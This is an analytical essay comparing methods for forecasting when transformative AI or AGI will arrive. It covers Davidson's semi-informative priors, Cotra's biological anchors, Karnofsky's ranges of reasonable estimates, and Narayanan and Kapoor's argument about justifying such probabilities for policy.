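| Cotra's report | Reviewers | 18% | 50% (2050) | 80% |
| Base-rate report | Karnofsky | 8% | 13% (2060) | 20% |
| Base-rate report | Reviewers | 8% | No figure | 18% |

The readings agree closely, so on interpretation Karnofsky did well.

To check the inference, the reviewers fitted smooth curves to each source and to combinations of them. The curves gave 8–25% by 2036, 11–42% by 2060 and 18–80% by 2100. The reviewers judged Karnofsky's forecast to be in line with the curves, but his 50% for 2060 is above the highest one. This seems to be mostly a problem with the curves, which the reviewers fitted only to the figures for 2036 and 2100. For example, the curves for Cotra's report give about 40% by 2060, although her own figure was already 50% by 2050.

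It's better to compare Karnofsky's estimate with his sources directly. For 2060, the survey gives 49%, Cotra gives something over 50%, and the base-rate report gives 13%. His 50% is close to the first two, so he must have either given the base-rate report little weight or raised his figure because he thought his target was slightly easier to reach than theirs. Either choice is defensible, but he didn't explain how he combined the sources, and the reviewers recommended that he state the weights.

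Other people can repeat checks like these and correct them. One commenter noticed that the reviewers had swapped two of Cotra's figures, and the reviewers fixed the table.

The reviewers were least thorough on representativeness. Six of the nine pieces came from Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's own organisation, as he had acknowledged. The reviewers suggested other work he could have included but didn't examine whether it would have changed his conclusions, and they still found the selection representative. It is hard to do much better without deciding which evidence on timelines is good, and that decision again depends on the judge's own opinions.

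## The view that a reasonable estimate lies between defensible bounds

The ranges that Karnofsky said he could sympathise with come from asking how low or how high an estimate of AI timelines can go before its author has to claim something very hard to defend. People who take this approach build a simple model and run it twice, first giving each uncertain input the lowest value they think somebody could argue for, then the highest. Any estimate between the two results counts as reasonable. Someone whose estimate falls outside may still be right, but needs to give either a reason to push an input further or evidence the model doesn't include.

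Proponents of this view hope that people can agree about extremes more easily than about a best guess. Two forecasters who can't settle whether AGI has a 5% or a 15% chance of arriving within 15 years may both think that an estimate of 0.01% needs explaining. People use two detailed models from Open Philanthropy to set such bounds. Tom Davidson's model leaves out almost everything we know about AI, while Ajeya Cotra's estimates how much computing power transformative AI would need.

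### Treating each year as a failed attempt

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, asks what chance of AGI by 2036 a person should give if they went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began. Each year this person hears only how much effort has gone into AI research and that nobody has built AGI, which by Davidson's definition must cost no more than a human doing the same work.

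In the simplest version of the model, every year is a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Because the chance is unknown, each failure is a reason to think it is lower. Laplace's rule for such cases amounts to pretending we have already seen one success and one failure. Before the first trial the chance of success is 1/2, and after n failures it is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, which makes the chance of AGI 1/66 in 2021 and about 20% over the 16 years to 2036.

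By the same rule, however, the founders of the field should have given themselves a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely go that fast, and anyone in 1956 could have known it. Davidson therefore replaces the 1/2 with a lower first-trial probability, p. With p = 1/300, we pretend to have seen one success in 300 earlier trials. The pretended success is what Davidson calls a virtual success. After n real failures there is still one success, now in 300 + n trials, so the chance on the next trial is

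1/(1/p + n)

After 64 failures, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/364. The chance of failing in 2021 is 363/364, the chance of failing again in 2022 is 364/365, and so on up to 378/379 in 2036. Multiplying the 16 fractions gives 363/379, because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Years of research for an even chance, seen from 1956 |
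|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 999 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 299 |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 99 |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 1 |

The last column makes the numbers easier to judge. To get 1.5% from this rule, a person must have thought in 1956 that AGI would more likely than not take about a thousand years. The 64 years of failure that followed only lower that person's estimate of the annual chance from 1/1000 to 1/1064. Davidson finds that decades of failed attempts by AI researchers, which sceptics often cite, can't by themselves justify a chance much below 5% by 2036. Anyone who goes lower must have expected AGI to be extremely hard from the start, or be relying on evidence outside the model.

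Two other inputs matter less. One is the number of virtual successes, which sets how much each failure lowers the estimated chance of success. If p is 1/100 and 100 trials fail, the chance on the next trial falls to 1/200 with one virtual success. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) compares this with ten virtual successes, with which the chance falls only to 1/110 because the larger number represents more initial confidence about how hard the problem is. With a tenth of a virtual success, it would fall to 1/1100. Davidson thinks that, for 100 failures, the drop to 1/1100 is much too large and the drop to 1/110 is too small. He prefers a value between a half and one, and at p = 1/300 that choice moves the result for 2036 only between 3.6% and 4.2%.

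The estimate also depends on the start date. Counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, removes 44 failures and raises the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. Counting from 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, lowers it to 0.2%, but treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. If we weight each year by technological progress, all the time before 1956 amounts to about 139 modern years, and the estimate is 3.1%.

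### Where the lowest and highest inputs come from

The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson takes it from four reference classes:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build.** He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he suggests a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which means p is about 1/300. An optimist could say 50% within 50 years, or about 1/50.
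- **Technologies that fields are trying to build now.** If the method gave every one of them a high chance, we would have to expect an implausible number of revolutions per decade. This suggests a p below 1/100.
- **Inventions that transformed work and society.** Davidson assumes that history contains two. Since AGI would be only one of the possible inventions of this kind, p should be below about 1/130.
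- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians solve about one in 170 of the open ones each year. These are the best data of the four, but proving a conjecture isn't much like building AGI.

From these he prefers a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, and says anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be difficult to justify. He also says that all four arguments are fairly weak and that a reasonable estimate could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

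The result also depends on what counts as a trial. A trial can be a calendar year, but AI research has been growing faster than most fields, so a year of it now contains more effort than usual. Davidson's second definition is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years devoted to AI so far. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, while the number of American researchers across all fields had been growing by 4.3%, so by this definition trials happen more than twice as fast as in a typical field. His third definition is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. Trials then happen even faster, because computing gets cheaper and companies spend more on it.

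| What counts as a trial | Low p, cautious growth forecasts | Central p and forecasts | High p, fast growth forecasts | Same as previous column, counting from about 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson takes a weighted average of these versions, then adjusts the weights by how well each version predicted that there would be no AGI by 2020. Suppose first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 start with equal weights. Under these versions, the chance of 64 years without AGI was 12%, 61% and 94% respectively, so their weights become about 7%, 36% and 56%. The combined chance of AGI by 2036 then drops from 9.5% to 5.4%, mostly because the 1/10 version, which made AGI by 2020 likely, has lost most of its weight.

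Davidson's overall low estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 is 1%. It uses p = 1/1000, ignores computing power, and starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. His high estimate is 18%, from p = 1/100, mostly late start dates, and most of the weight on researchers and computing power. His central estimate is 8%. For 2100, the low, central and high estimates are 5%, 20% and 35%. He calls the low and high estimates "reasonable bounds", but also quite extreme, because each pushes several independent inputs in the same direction.

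The bounds are useful because we can work backwards from an estimate to the claim it depends on. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI by 2036 a 0.1% chance. In the calendar-year version, that requires a first-trial probability of about 1/16,000. The sceptic must either have thought that AI research would probably take some 16,000 years or have a reason that the model ignores, such as an argument that AGI is impossible, and we can ask which.

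Working backwards from a high estimate is less informative. When the calendar-year version counts trials from 1956, the 64 failures keep its result at or below 20%, however high the first-trial probability is. An estimate of 50% therefore can't result from setting that probability too high. It must come from evidence about AI or from a different way of counting trials, and the model can't be used to judge whether that evidence is good.

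### What the rule makes of the last six years

Running the model again today shows how much it leaves out. If there is no AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failed years. With p = 1/300, the chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036 is then 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%.

Most of the fall from 4.2% comes from having ten years left instead of 16. The chance over the next ten years was 2.68% (10/373) in 2020 and is 2.64% (10/379) in 2026. The ten-year chance has therefore fallen by 0.04 percentage points, and it would have fallen by the same amount if researchers had achieved nothing since 2020.

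Davidson's model deliberately excludes what AI systems can do, how their abilities compare with ours, and what AI researchers expect. He wanted a starting point that people could adjust, and in 2021 he thought the obvious adjustment for the near term was downwards, because the best systems were so far from AGI. If we assume AGI won't arrive by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%. A forecaster who thinks AI systems are now close to AGI would adjust upwards, perhaps by a lot. The 1% and 18% are therefore bounds on the starting estimate, and we can't call a forecaster unreasonable for ending up outside them after looking at the evidence.

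Allowing the chance of success to vary from year to year, as it surely does, changes the estimate less than one might expect. Davidson tried a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so that early success is very unlikely. He kept the chance of success within the first 100 years fixed, and the estimate rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with 100. It rose because, with that total fixed, making success less likely in the first few decades makes it more likely later. But these versions assume that we don't know how many of the achievements are still missing, and most people who argue about timelines think they know something about that.

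### Biological anchors and their three settings

Cotra's 2020 report, known as "biological anchors", uses much more information. According to Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, its central question is when someone will be able to afford to train an AI model as large as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do. Training is trial and error on a huge scale, and its cost depends on the size of the model and how much computation each attempt at the task takes.

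One side of the calculation is the amount of computation needed. Cotra assumes the model would have to be about ten times the size of a human brain, to allow for brains being more efficient. The length of the task is much harder to settle. If AI can learn to write a scientific paper by learning to write one good sentence after another, each attempt is short and training is fairly cheap. If it has to attempt whole research projects and learn from how they turn out, each attempt could take the equivalent of weeks or months of thought. At 2021 prices, training at the expensive end would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

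The other part of the forecast is how much computation a developer could buy. That depends on how fast hardware gets cheaper, how fast algorithms improve, and how much companies will spend, which Cotra thinks could eventually reach $1 trillion or more for one model. The forecast date is when developers can afford the computation they need.

Cotra estimates the amount of computation needed in several ways based on biology, called anchors, rather than choosing a single figure. The highest anchor uses all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the history of evolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* notes that she reserves 10% of the probability for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

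Davidson gives a similar but simpler calculation. It assumes that AGI needs at least 10²¹ computer operations, about what it takes to run a human brain for two weeks, and probably no more than evolution's 10⁴¹. That range spans 20 factors of ten. If we reserve 20% of the probability for AGI needing more than evolution's total and spread the rest evenly, each factor of ten gets 4%. By Davidson's count, training runs up to 2020 had covered 2.7 of the 20 without producing AGI, which leaves about 89% of the original probability.

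Suppose that computing becomes 100 times cheaper by 2036 and that spending on the largest training run rises from $4.6 million to $100 million. Together those changes add about 3.3 factors of ten, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.3 × 4%, divided by 89%, or about 15%. If spending rises to $100 billion instead, the chance is 29%. A thousandfold difference in spending only roughly doubles the answer, which is why someone might hope to bound it without knowing the inputs well. The calculation assumes that the probability is spread evenly over the 20 factors of ten. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the whole approach because he thinks biology's use of computation is weak evidence of what engineers will need.

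Cotra gave her inputs three settings. The conservative setting gives a 2% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of 2090. Her best guess gives 18% and 2050, and the aggressive setting gives 45% and 2040.

Cotra's dates of 2040 and 2090 are the medians of two probability curves separate from her best guess, and each curve extends far on both sides of its median. The dates are not the ends of a 90% or 95% confidence interval. Her best guess gives an 18% chance that AI arrives by 2036 and about a 20% chance that it arrives after 2100 or never, so at least 38% of the probability lies outside the years 2040 to 2090.

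No one also worked out how likely the right inputs are to lie between the two settings. Suppose a model has five independent inputs, and we set each to a value that we think has a one-in-ten chance of being too moderate. The chance that all five are too moderate is one in 100,000. The inputs to a real model aren't fully independent, but a setting that pushes them all in the same direction is still more extreme than any one of its values.

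The settings can also be too narrow, because they only cover what Cotra was prepared to defend. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* puts different inputs into the same framework and gets a median of 2036 for when the computing power will be available, with a 10% chance by 2025 and 75% by 2052. Its central estimate is earlier than the median of Cotra's aggressive setting.

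### Bounding instead of pinpointing

Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's biological anchors model but still relies on it. *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* contrasts the model with climate modeling, in which scientists try to include each major influence on temperature, estimate each as well as they can, and add them up to a prediction. Cotra's model omits things that will almost certainly matter. For example, developers may struggle to find the right training data, or may discover a much more efficient method. Karnofsky also doubts that anyone will build transformative AI through one gigantic training run. He expects many narrower systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually become more general.

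A model like that can't pinpoint the most likely year, but he thinks it can still indicate which probabilities would be surprising. He puts a range around each of his three estimates, and would struggle to understand the reasoning behind an estimate outside that range.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25–75% |
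| 2100 | About two-thirds | One third to 90% |

He argues that by 2060 developers could afford training runs nearly as large as the largest in Cotra's model, and would have had about 40 years to solve everything else, roughly the time between the Apple IIe computer and when he was writing. Someone who puts the probability by 2060 below 25% has to explain why plentiful computing power and 40 years of well-funded work would probably not be enough. He thinks a probability above 75% is very confident for something so far off.

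The year 2100 is further from today than the invention of programmable digital computers, and by then developers could repeat all of evolution's computation. For 2036, Karnofsky doesn't go below 10%, because Cotra's model contains plausible scenarios in which there is enough computing power by then. He doesn't go above 50% because every case he has heard for AI that soon needs several uncertain things to go right.

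### Whether the ranges depend on the judge

Taken literally, Karnofsky's test depends on what he already believes, since the criterion is whether he has a "hard time seeing where someone was coming from". His own estimate for 2060 is in the exact middle of the range, as we would expect if he had started from it and moved outward until he felt uncomfortable.

But he also gives reasons that don't depend on his own estimate. Anyone can check whether Cotra's projections imply plentiful computing power by 2060. A forecaster who says 10% can answer that the projections are wrong, or that AI can't learn some essential task by trial and error, however much computing power it has. This improves on Kokotajlo calling a median of 50 years or more "pretty silly", because people who disagree can see what they would need to argue.

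Plentiful computing power doesn't explain why the lower limit should be 25% instead of 15% or 35%, though. To test how much the limits depend on the judge, we could give the same arguments to people whose own estimates for 2060 were, say, 20% and 80%, and ask each for the lowest and highest defensible figures. If both put the lower limit near 25%, it would be a much better standard than if each drew a range around their own estimate.

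Karnofsky's limits don't match those of the model he takes them from. Cotra's conservative setting gives 2% by 2036 and her best guess gives 18%, but Karnofsky has little sympathy for anyone below 10%. He can reach 10% by giving the two settings equal weight. But then the lower limit depends on how likely he thinks the conservative setting is to be right, which is most of what he and a sceptic disagree about.

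The disagreement with Davidson is larger. His bounds for 2100 are 5% and 35%, while Karnofsky's are one third and 90%, so their ranges barely overlap. Karnofsky would find it hard to sympathise with Davidson's central estimate of 20%, and his own estimate of two thirds is nearly double Davidson's upper bound. They worked for the same organisation and don't obviously disagree about the facts. But Karnofsky uses evidence about computing power and progress in AI that Davidson deliberately excludes, and they forecast slightly different things. We therefore learn little from a range of defensible estimates until we know which evidence its author allowed.

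Davidson's range also depends partly on who is judging. Two people who enter the same inputs will get the same result, which is an advantage over unexplained intuition. But he set the weights on the different versions by intuition, and he says he sometimes used his sense of a reasonable final probability to limit the inputs. There are good reasons for this, since an absurd result can expose a bad assumption, but it also means that someone with different intuitions about the answer could end up with different bounds. One of the report's academic reviewers would have preferred a set of weighted probabilities to any single number.

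A reader can also check what a forecaster at the edge of a range would have to believe. Suppose a forecaster takes the lowest figure in each of Karnofsky's ranges: 10% by 2036, 25% by 2060 and one third by 2100. The chance that AI arrives in any given year, if it hasn't already, then averages about 0.8% between 2036 and 2060 but only about 0.3% between 2060 and 2100. So this forecaster must believe that the annual chance is much lower after 2060 than in the decades just before. That is a possible view, because a failure to build AI with so much computing power available would suggest some deep obstacle. But the forecaster has to defend it, and someone who looked at the three ranges separately wouldn't notice that they require it.

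Ranges also go out of date. Karnofsky wrote his in the early 2020s, and the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* now says that one forecast, centred on the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible". A forecaster who gives more than 50% by 2036 today isn't necessarily being unreasonable, even though that is outside Karnofsky's range.

### Which way "conservative" points

In the timelines literature, a "conservative" estimate is a late one and an "aggressive" estimate is an early one. "Conservative" has other meanings elsewhere, and when applied to AI timelines, some can imply an earlier estimate and others a later one.

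Being conservative can mean staying close to received opinion. Karnofsky says he intuitively prefers to err on the conservative side. He thinks Cotra's model is more likely to put AI too late than too early, yet his own best guesses are similar to hers. If he would be mildly surprised by something not happening, he normally gives it a 60–65% chance. For transformative AI by 2060 he says 50% instead, because he thinks the burden of proof is on those who make such an unusual claim. In 2021 an estimate close to received opinion was also a late one, but at a company where everybody expects AGI within three years, a late date is the unconventional view.

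"Conservative" can also mean cautious about harm. An engineer who makes a conservative assumption about the load on a bridge assumes a heavy one. If we are worried that AI will arrive before anyone has made it safe, the cautious assumption is that it arrives early. The actuaries' standard allows a margin for bad outcomes, which would therefore make a timeline estimate earlier, whereas Karnofsky's adjustment makes it later. He gives the size of his adjustment, so a reader can undo it, but a reader who sees only the word "conservative" may correct in the wrong direction.

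Sometimes "conservative" and "aggressive" describe how much an author is claiming. In Davidson's reference classes, the "conservative" upper bound on the first-trial probability is 1/100 and the "aggressive" one is 1/300. The 1/300 bound is aggressive because it rules out more values, even though it implies a later date for AGI.

A conservative input doesn't always produce a later estimate, even if everyone agrees that "conservative" means late. Davidson tried two biological assumptions about the computing power needed for AGI. The aggressive one gives AGI a 50% chance by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in 30 years. The conservative one doesn't reach 50% until a training run uses as much computation as evolution did. Averaged over his two spending forecasts, the aggressive assumption gives about a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, and the conservative one gives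 about 17%.

The reason is that attempts to build AGI have failed so far. By 2020 the largest training run had used close to the amount of computation a brain performs in 30 years. On the aggressive assumption, AGI should have had about an even chance of existing by then, so its absence lowers the estimate substantially. Davidson pairs the conservative assumption with a late start date, which leaves few failures to count. He finds something similar when he starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. Raising the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/50 increases the chance of AGI by 2036 from 1.2% to 7.9%, but raising it further to 1/10 reduces the chance to 5.9%, because so many failures despite such a high initial probability suggest that AGI can't be built. Finding a bound therefore requires checking how each input changes the result, since the input that sounds more cautious may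 not give the lower estimate.

### What "at least 10%" can support

A lower bound is easier to defend than a best guess because it needs only part of the picture. Let w be the probability that some particular route to transformative AI is open, q the chance of AI by 2036 if it is, and r the chance if it isn't. Then the overall chance is

w × q + (1 − w) × r

Since r can't be negative, the total is at least w × q. Suppose we give a 25% chance to training needing as little compute as Cotra's less demanding anchors imply, and a 40% chance that, if so, developers solve the remaining problems by 2036. The overall chance is then at least 0.25 × 0.40, or 10%. We don't need to estimate the chance of success in the other 75% of cases, because they can only add to the total.

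This is why omitting possible breakthroughs does little damage to a lower bound: they are extra routes, so including them would raise the estimate. Omitting obstacles is more serious. If we set q by asking only whether developers can afford the computing power, and forget that they also need data and suitable training tasks, then q is too high and 10% isn't a lower bound. A sceptic should therefore dispute the 40% rather than object that AI might never follow Cotra's route, because the 25% already allows for that.

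An upper bound on the chance of AI by 2036 needs an argument about what would prevent it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI must learn from very long tasks, and an 85% chance that, if so, there won't be enough computing power by 2036. Then there is at least a 51% chance that AI doesn't arrive by 2036, and at most a 49% chance that it does. A breakthrough that let AI learn from long tasks with little computing power would be a serious problem for this bound, because it would remove the obstacle.

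We can't infer the median from either kind of bound. Consider three forecasters who agree that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 is at least 10%. The first gives it 10% by 2036 and 15% by 2100, and thinks it will probably never come. The second gives it 12% by 2036 and has a median of 2060. The third gives it 80% by 2036. An argument that the chance is at least 10% gives us no reason to prefer one of these forecasts over the others. It would be a mistake to treat the 10% as a cautious version of the third forecaster's view, or to place the best guess a little above 10% because that is the only number available.

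Some decisions need only the lower bound. Karnofsky wanted to decide how seriously to take the possibility of transformative AI this century, which doesn't require a median. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion now on a precaution that would save $20 billion if transformative AI arrives by 2036 and nothing otherwise. The precaution pays for itself on average if the chance of arrival by then is above 5%. All three forecasters, and anyone else who accepts the 10%, should support it. Davidson's range of 1–18% wouldn't settle the question, because it includes figures above and below 5%.

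A foundation deciding whether to spend its endowment by 2035 or spread it out until 2070 needs more than a lower bound. It should spend most of the money soon if the third forecaster is right, but keep much of it for later if the second is right. Knowing that the chance by 2036 is at least 10% gives the foundation a reason to spend something early, but isn't enough to decide how much.

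## The view that an estimate must be justified to those who doubt it

A foundation can act on a 10% chance of transformative AI as soon as its trustees believe the figure, but a government that acts on it may restrict what other people build, sell or publish, and many of those people won't believe it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the government owes these people an explanation and that forecasters haven't supplied one. The essay is about the probability that AI causes human extinction, and only some of its reasoning applies to timelines.

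### Three ways to convince a sceptic

If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask how they knew. Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can answer in basically three ways: by induction, by deduction or by appeal to judgement.

Induction starts from past cases. A car insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, and although nobody can prove which drivers are similar enough, the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. To estimate the risk of extinction through AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor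 object that none of these helps predict whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster can instead deduce a probability from a theory, as poker players do when they work out the odds of a hand. Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroid impact as the one extinction risk whose probability we can calculate. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. They can then use data from nuclear tests and a few assumptions from physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and governance, and it isn't clear what equations would describe them.

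That leaves subjective judgement, in which the forecaster weighs everything and gives a number. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that judgement also needs an inductive or deductive basis, and only lets the forecaster avoid explaining it. A good track record can't replace the explanation. Being good at predicting elections wouldn't make someone's claims about aliens believable, and a habit of overestimating tiny probabilities barely affects a forecaster's score. Even after a months-long tournament on existential risk, the participants' estimates differed by orders of magnitude.

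A good quantitative model wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a forecaster also has to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. That chance can't be calculated from the model itself, so the forecaster always has to guess it.

### How much of this applies to timelines

Timelines are easier to justify by induction. A forecaster who projects computing power, spending or benchmark scores two years ahead can test the same method on earlier two-year periods. Past cases are weaker evidence about AGI itself. With Davidson's preferred inputs, even his simplest model gave a probability of AGI by 2036 anywhere from 1.5% to 9%. That sixfold range is much wider than the insurer's 20%, but a sceptic can at least see where it comes from.

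Cotra's biological anchors resemble the asteroid calculation, since both extrapolate a trend until it crosses a threshold. The trend in computing power is reasonably well measured, but the threshold comes from assumptions about the human brain that Narayanan and Kapoor call far more tenuous than those about asteroids. Davidson's simple version puts the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ operations, so even a precise trend can't give a narrow range of dates.

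Asteroids also don't react to us. Malcolm Sharpe, a reader, noted in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, that scientists can leave human action out of the probability of an impact, whereas there would be no AI without human action. Timeline forecasters can partly address this problem by stating an assumption about what people will do, as the AI Futures Project does when it assumes that nobody slows development much.

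The argument about model error fully applies here. Neither Cotra's 10% probability that all her anchors are too low nor Davidson's 20% probability that AGI is impossible comes from data.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because these events aren't unique and forecasters can show skill at predicting them. But it is hard to find a milestone that matters. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, a milestone defined by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy, since we can't even infer from exam results whether AI will replace workers. A forecaster can therefore meet their objection by choosing a narrow target, but a sceptic can then accept the date and deny that the milestone matters. Most disputed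 estimates have broader targets, such as AI that outperforms people at every task, and those have no precedent.

### Who is owed an explanation

The essay's political argument would hold even if the forecasts were somewhat better. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby needn't give reasons, because we can decline the bet, but we can't opt out of a law. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government wants to stop companies from releasing AI models openly, it must be able to explain why to those who would lose by it, and it has to get that explanation from the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies and other private decision makers using the same forecasts.

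On this view, how well someone must justify an estimate depends on what they use it for. A student choosing a degree can rely on the hunch of a forecaster she trusts, but a legislature can't. We don't need to know the judge's own timelines to ask whether doubters can examine the reasons for an estimate. The phrase "reasonable people" is harder to apply, because somebody has to decide who counts as reasonable. A government that counted only people who shared its estimate would be reasoning in a circle, as Kokotajlo may have done with his range of reasonable medians.

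The principle also seems to protect only the people a policy restricts. Those who would suffer if AI arrived before anyone had prepared might reasonably reject inaction. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the asymmetry in a footnote, arguing that high estimates of risk are the ones that need defending because advocates are using them to justify limits on freedom. Low estimates will need the same scrutiny if anyone uses them for that purpose.

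Another commenter, Aryeh Englander, replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. He argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor have no basis for saying that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to make the risk worse. He is right about that claim, because it is also a forecast. But a government may still need better reasons to coerce people than to train its own officials, and many policies that depend on timelines coerce nobody.

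### Which claims are extraordinary

In 2021, Karnofsky asked how good the arguments for transformative AI this century must be before we take them seriously. Many people, including Karnofsky, at first found the claim too wild. He thinks this reaction usually means that some simple way of looking at the question makes the claim seem very improbable. For example, if a founder says her startup will be the next Google, we think of all the other startups, hardly any of which became anything like Google. That gives us a starting probability, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to move us from there to her claim.

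We can measure that burden using odds. Evidence that is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false doubles the odds of the claim, and so on in proportion. Davidson's central estimate, which leaves out almost everything about AI, is 20% by 2100, or odds of 1 to 4. Karnofsky's is two-thirds, or odds of 2 to 1. Moving from Davidson's estimate to Karnofsky's requires evidence about AI that is eight times as likely if AI arrives by 2100 as if it doesn't.

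| Claim | Starting probability | Karnofsky's estimate | Evidence must multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 8% | Over 10% | At least 1.3 |
| Transformative AI by 2060 | 13% | About 50% | About 7 |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 20% | About two-thirds | 8 |
| This is the most important century | 1 in 1,000 | 15–30% | At least 180 |
| This is the most important century | 1 in 100,000 | 15–30% | At least 18,000 |

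The last two rows are about Karnofsky's much bigger claim that this century may matter more than any other. If humanity's future is as long as its past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, and only one can be the most important. Karnofsky argues for starting with a probability near 1 in 1,000, because we live early in humanity's possible future and during unusually fast growth, and he accepts that this still leaves a large burden of proof. But someone can expect transformative AI by 2100 without believing that this century is the most important. A sceptic who rejects the date because the bigger claim sounds grandiose is asking for far too much evidence.

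The factor of eight depends on the starting estimate. A sceptic who prefers Davidson's low estimate of 5% by 2100 would need evidence that multiplies the odds by 38. Davidson's figures are for AGI, so the factor of eight is also slightly too high if transformative AI can arrive before AGI.

"No big change this century" is a forecast too. Its best support is that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, while transformative AI might mean growth of 100% a year or more. Karnofsky considers this a good reason to doubt that transformative AI will arrive by 2036. Over the whole of economic history, however, growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection of that trend has growth exploding between 2043 and 2065. The projection is weak evidence, because the model behind it doesn't fully fit the industrial revolution, and researchers disagree about whether growth accelerated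 steadily or in a few jumps. Karnofsky adds that today's growth can't last more than about another 80 centuries, but that gives little support for expecting a big change in this one.

The longer history makes it harder to treat "no change" as the answer that needs no argument. Davidson's simplest rule also makes this harder, because under that rule a 2% chance of AGI by 2100 corresponds to having expected, in 1956, to wait nearly 4,000 years for it.

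Sceptics also say that technologists have always claimed AGI was just around the corner. The review of old forecasts that Karnofsky relies on found that such hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial software for narrow tasks. Even a long run of false alarms would prove less than it seems to. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) points out that a cautious person warns about an event before it happens, so each warning looks wrong until the event comes. This excuses people who said AGI might be close, but not people who kept giving it a 90% chance within ten years.

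A careful sceptic can grant all this and still object, without claiming that AI will come late. She can say that the factor of eight has to come from evidence that takes much judgement to interpret, and that, as Karnofsky admits, no field of experts is devoted to the question. She can add that policy would remain unsettled even if everyone agreed on the date, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and create single points of failure. If we don't know whether a policy does good or harm, we can't decide whether to adopt it by multiplying its effect by the probability of AGI.

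### Declining to give a number

This is a strong argument against using a probability to justify a particular restriction. But a government that declines to estimate the probability still has to decide what to do. In the earlier example, the $1 billion precaution is worth its cost if the chance of transformative AI by 2036 is above 5%. A minister who says the chance is unknowable and doesn't buy the precaution has made the same choice as one who is sure the chance is below 5%. She may have other reasons, such as doubts about how much it would save, and some decision rules don't require a single probability. But the claim that nobody can know the chance doesn't favor refusing over buying.

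In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander describes the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy as arguing that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He says people did this with AI timelines for years, concluding "not soon" from "we have no idea when". His main target is the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press either, and that we should therefore go ahead with AI.

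Alexander tries to repair Cowen's argument. Cowen might mean that things rarely kill humanity, so the base rate is very low. The rate is about 0% if we count major inventions since agriculture, but about 100% if we count the times an early human species gave rise to a more intelligent one, which then wiped it out. We need an argument for preferring one count to the other. Or Cowen might mean that extinction is only one of 100 possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. That works only if the outcomes are equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by adding more harmless outcomes to the list. The same reasoning would make AGI in the next decade look improbable, because it could arrive in so many other decades.

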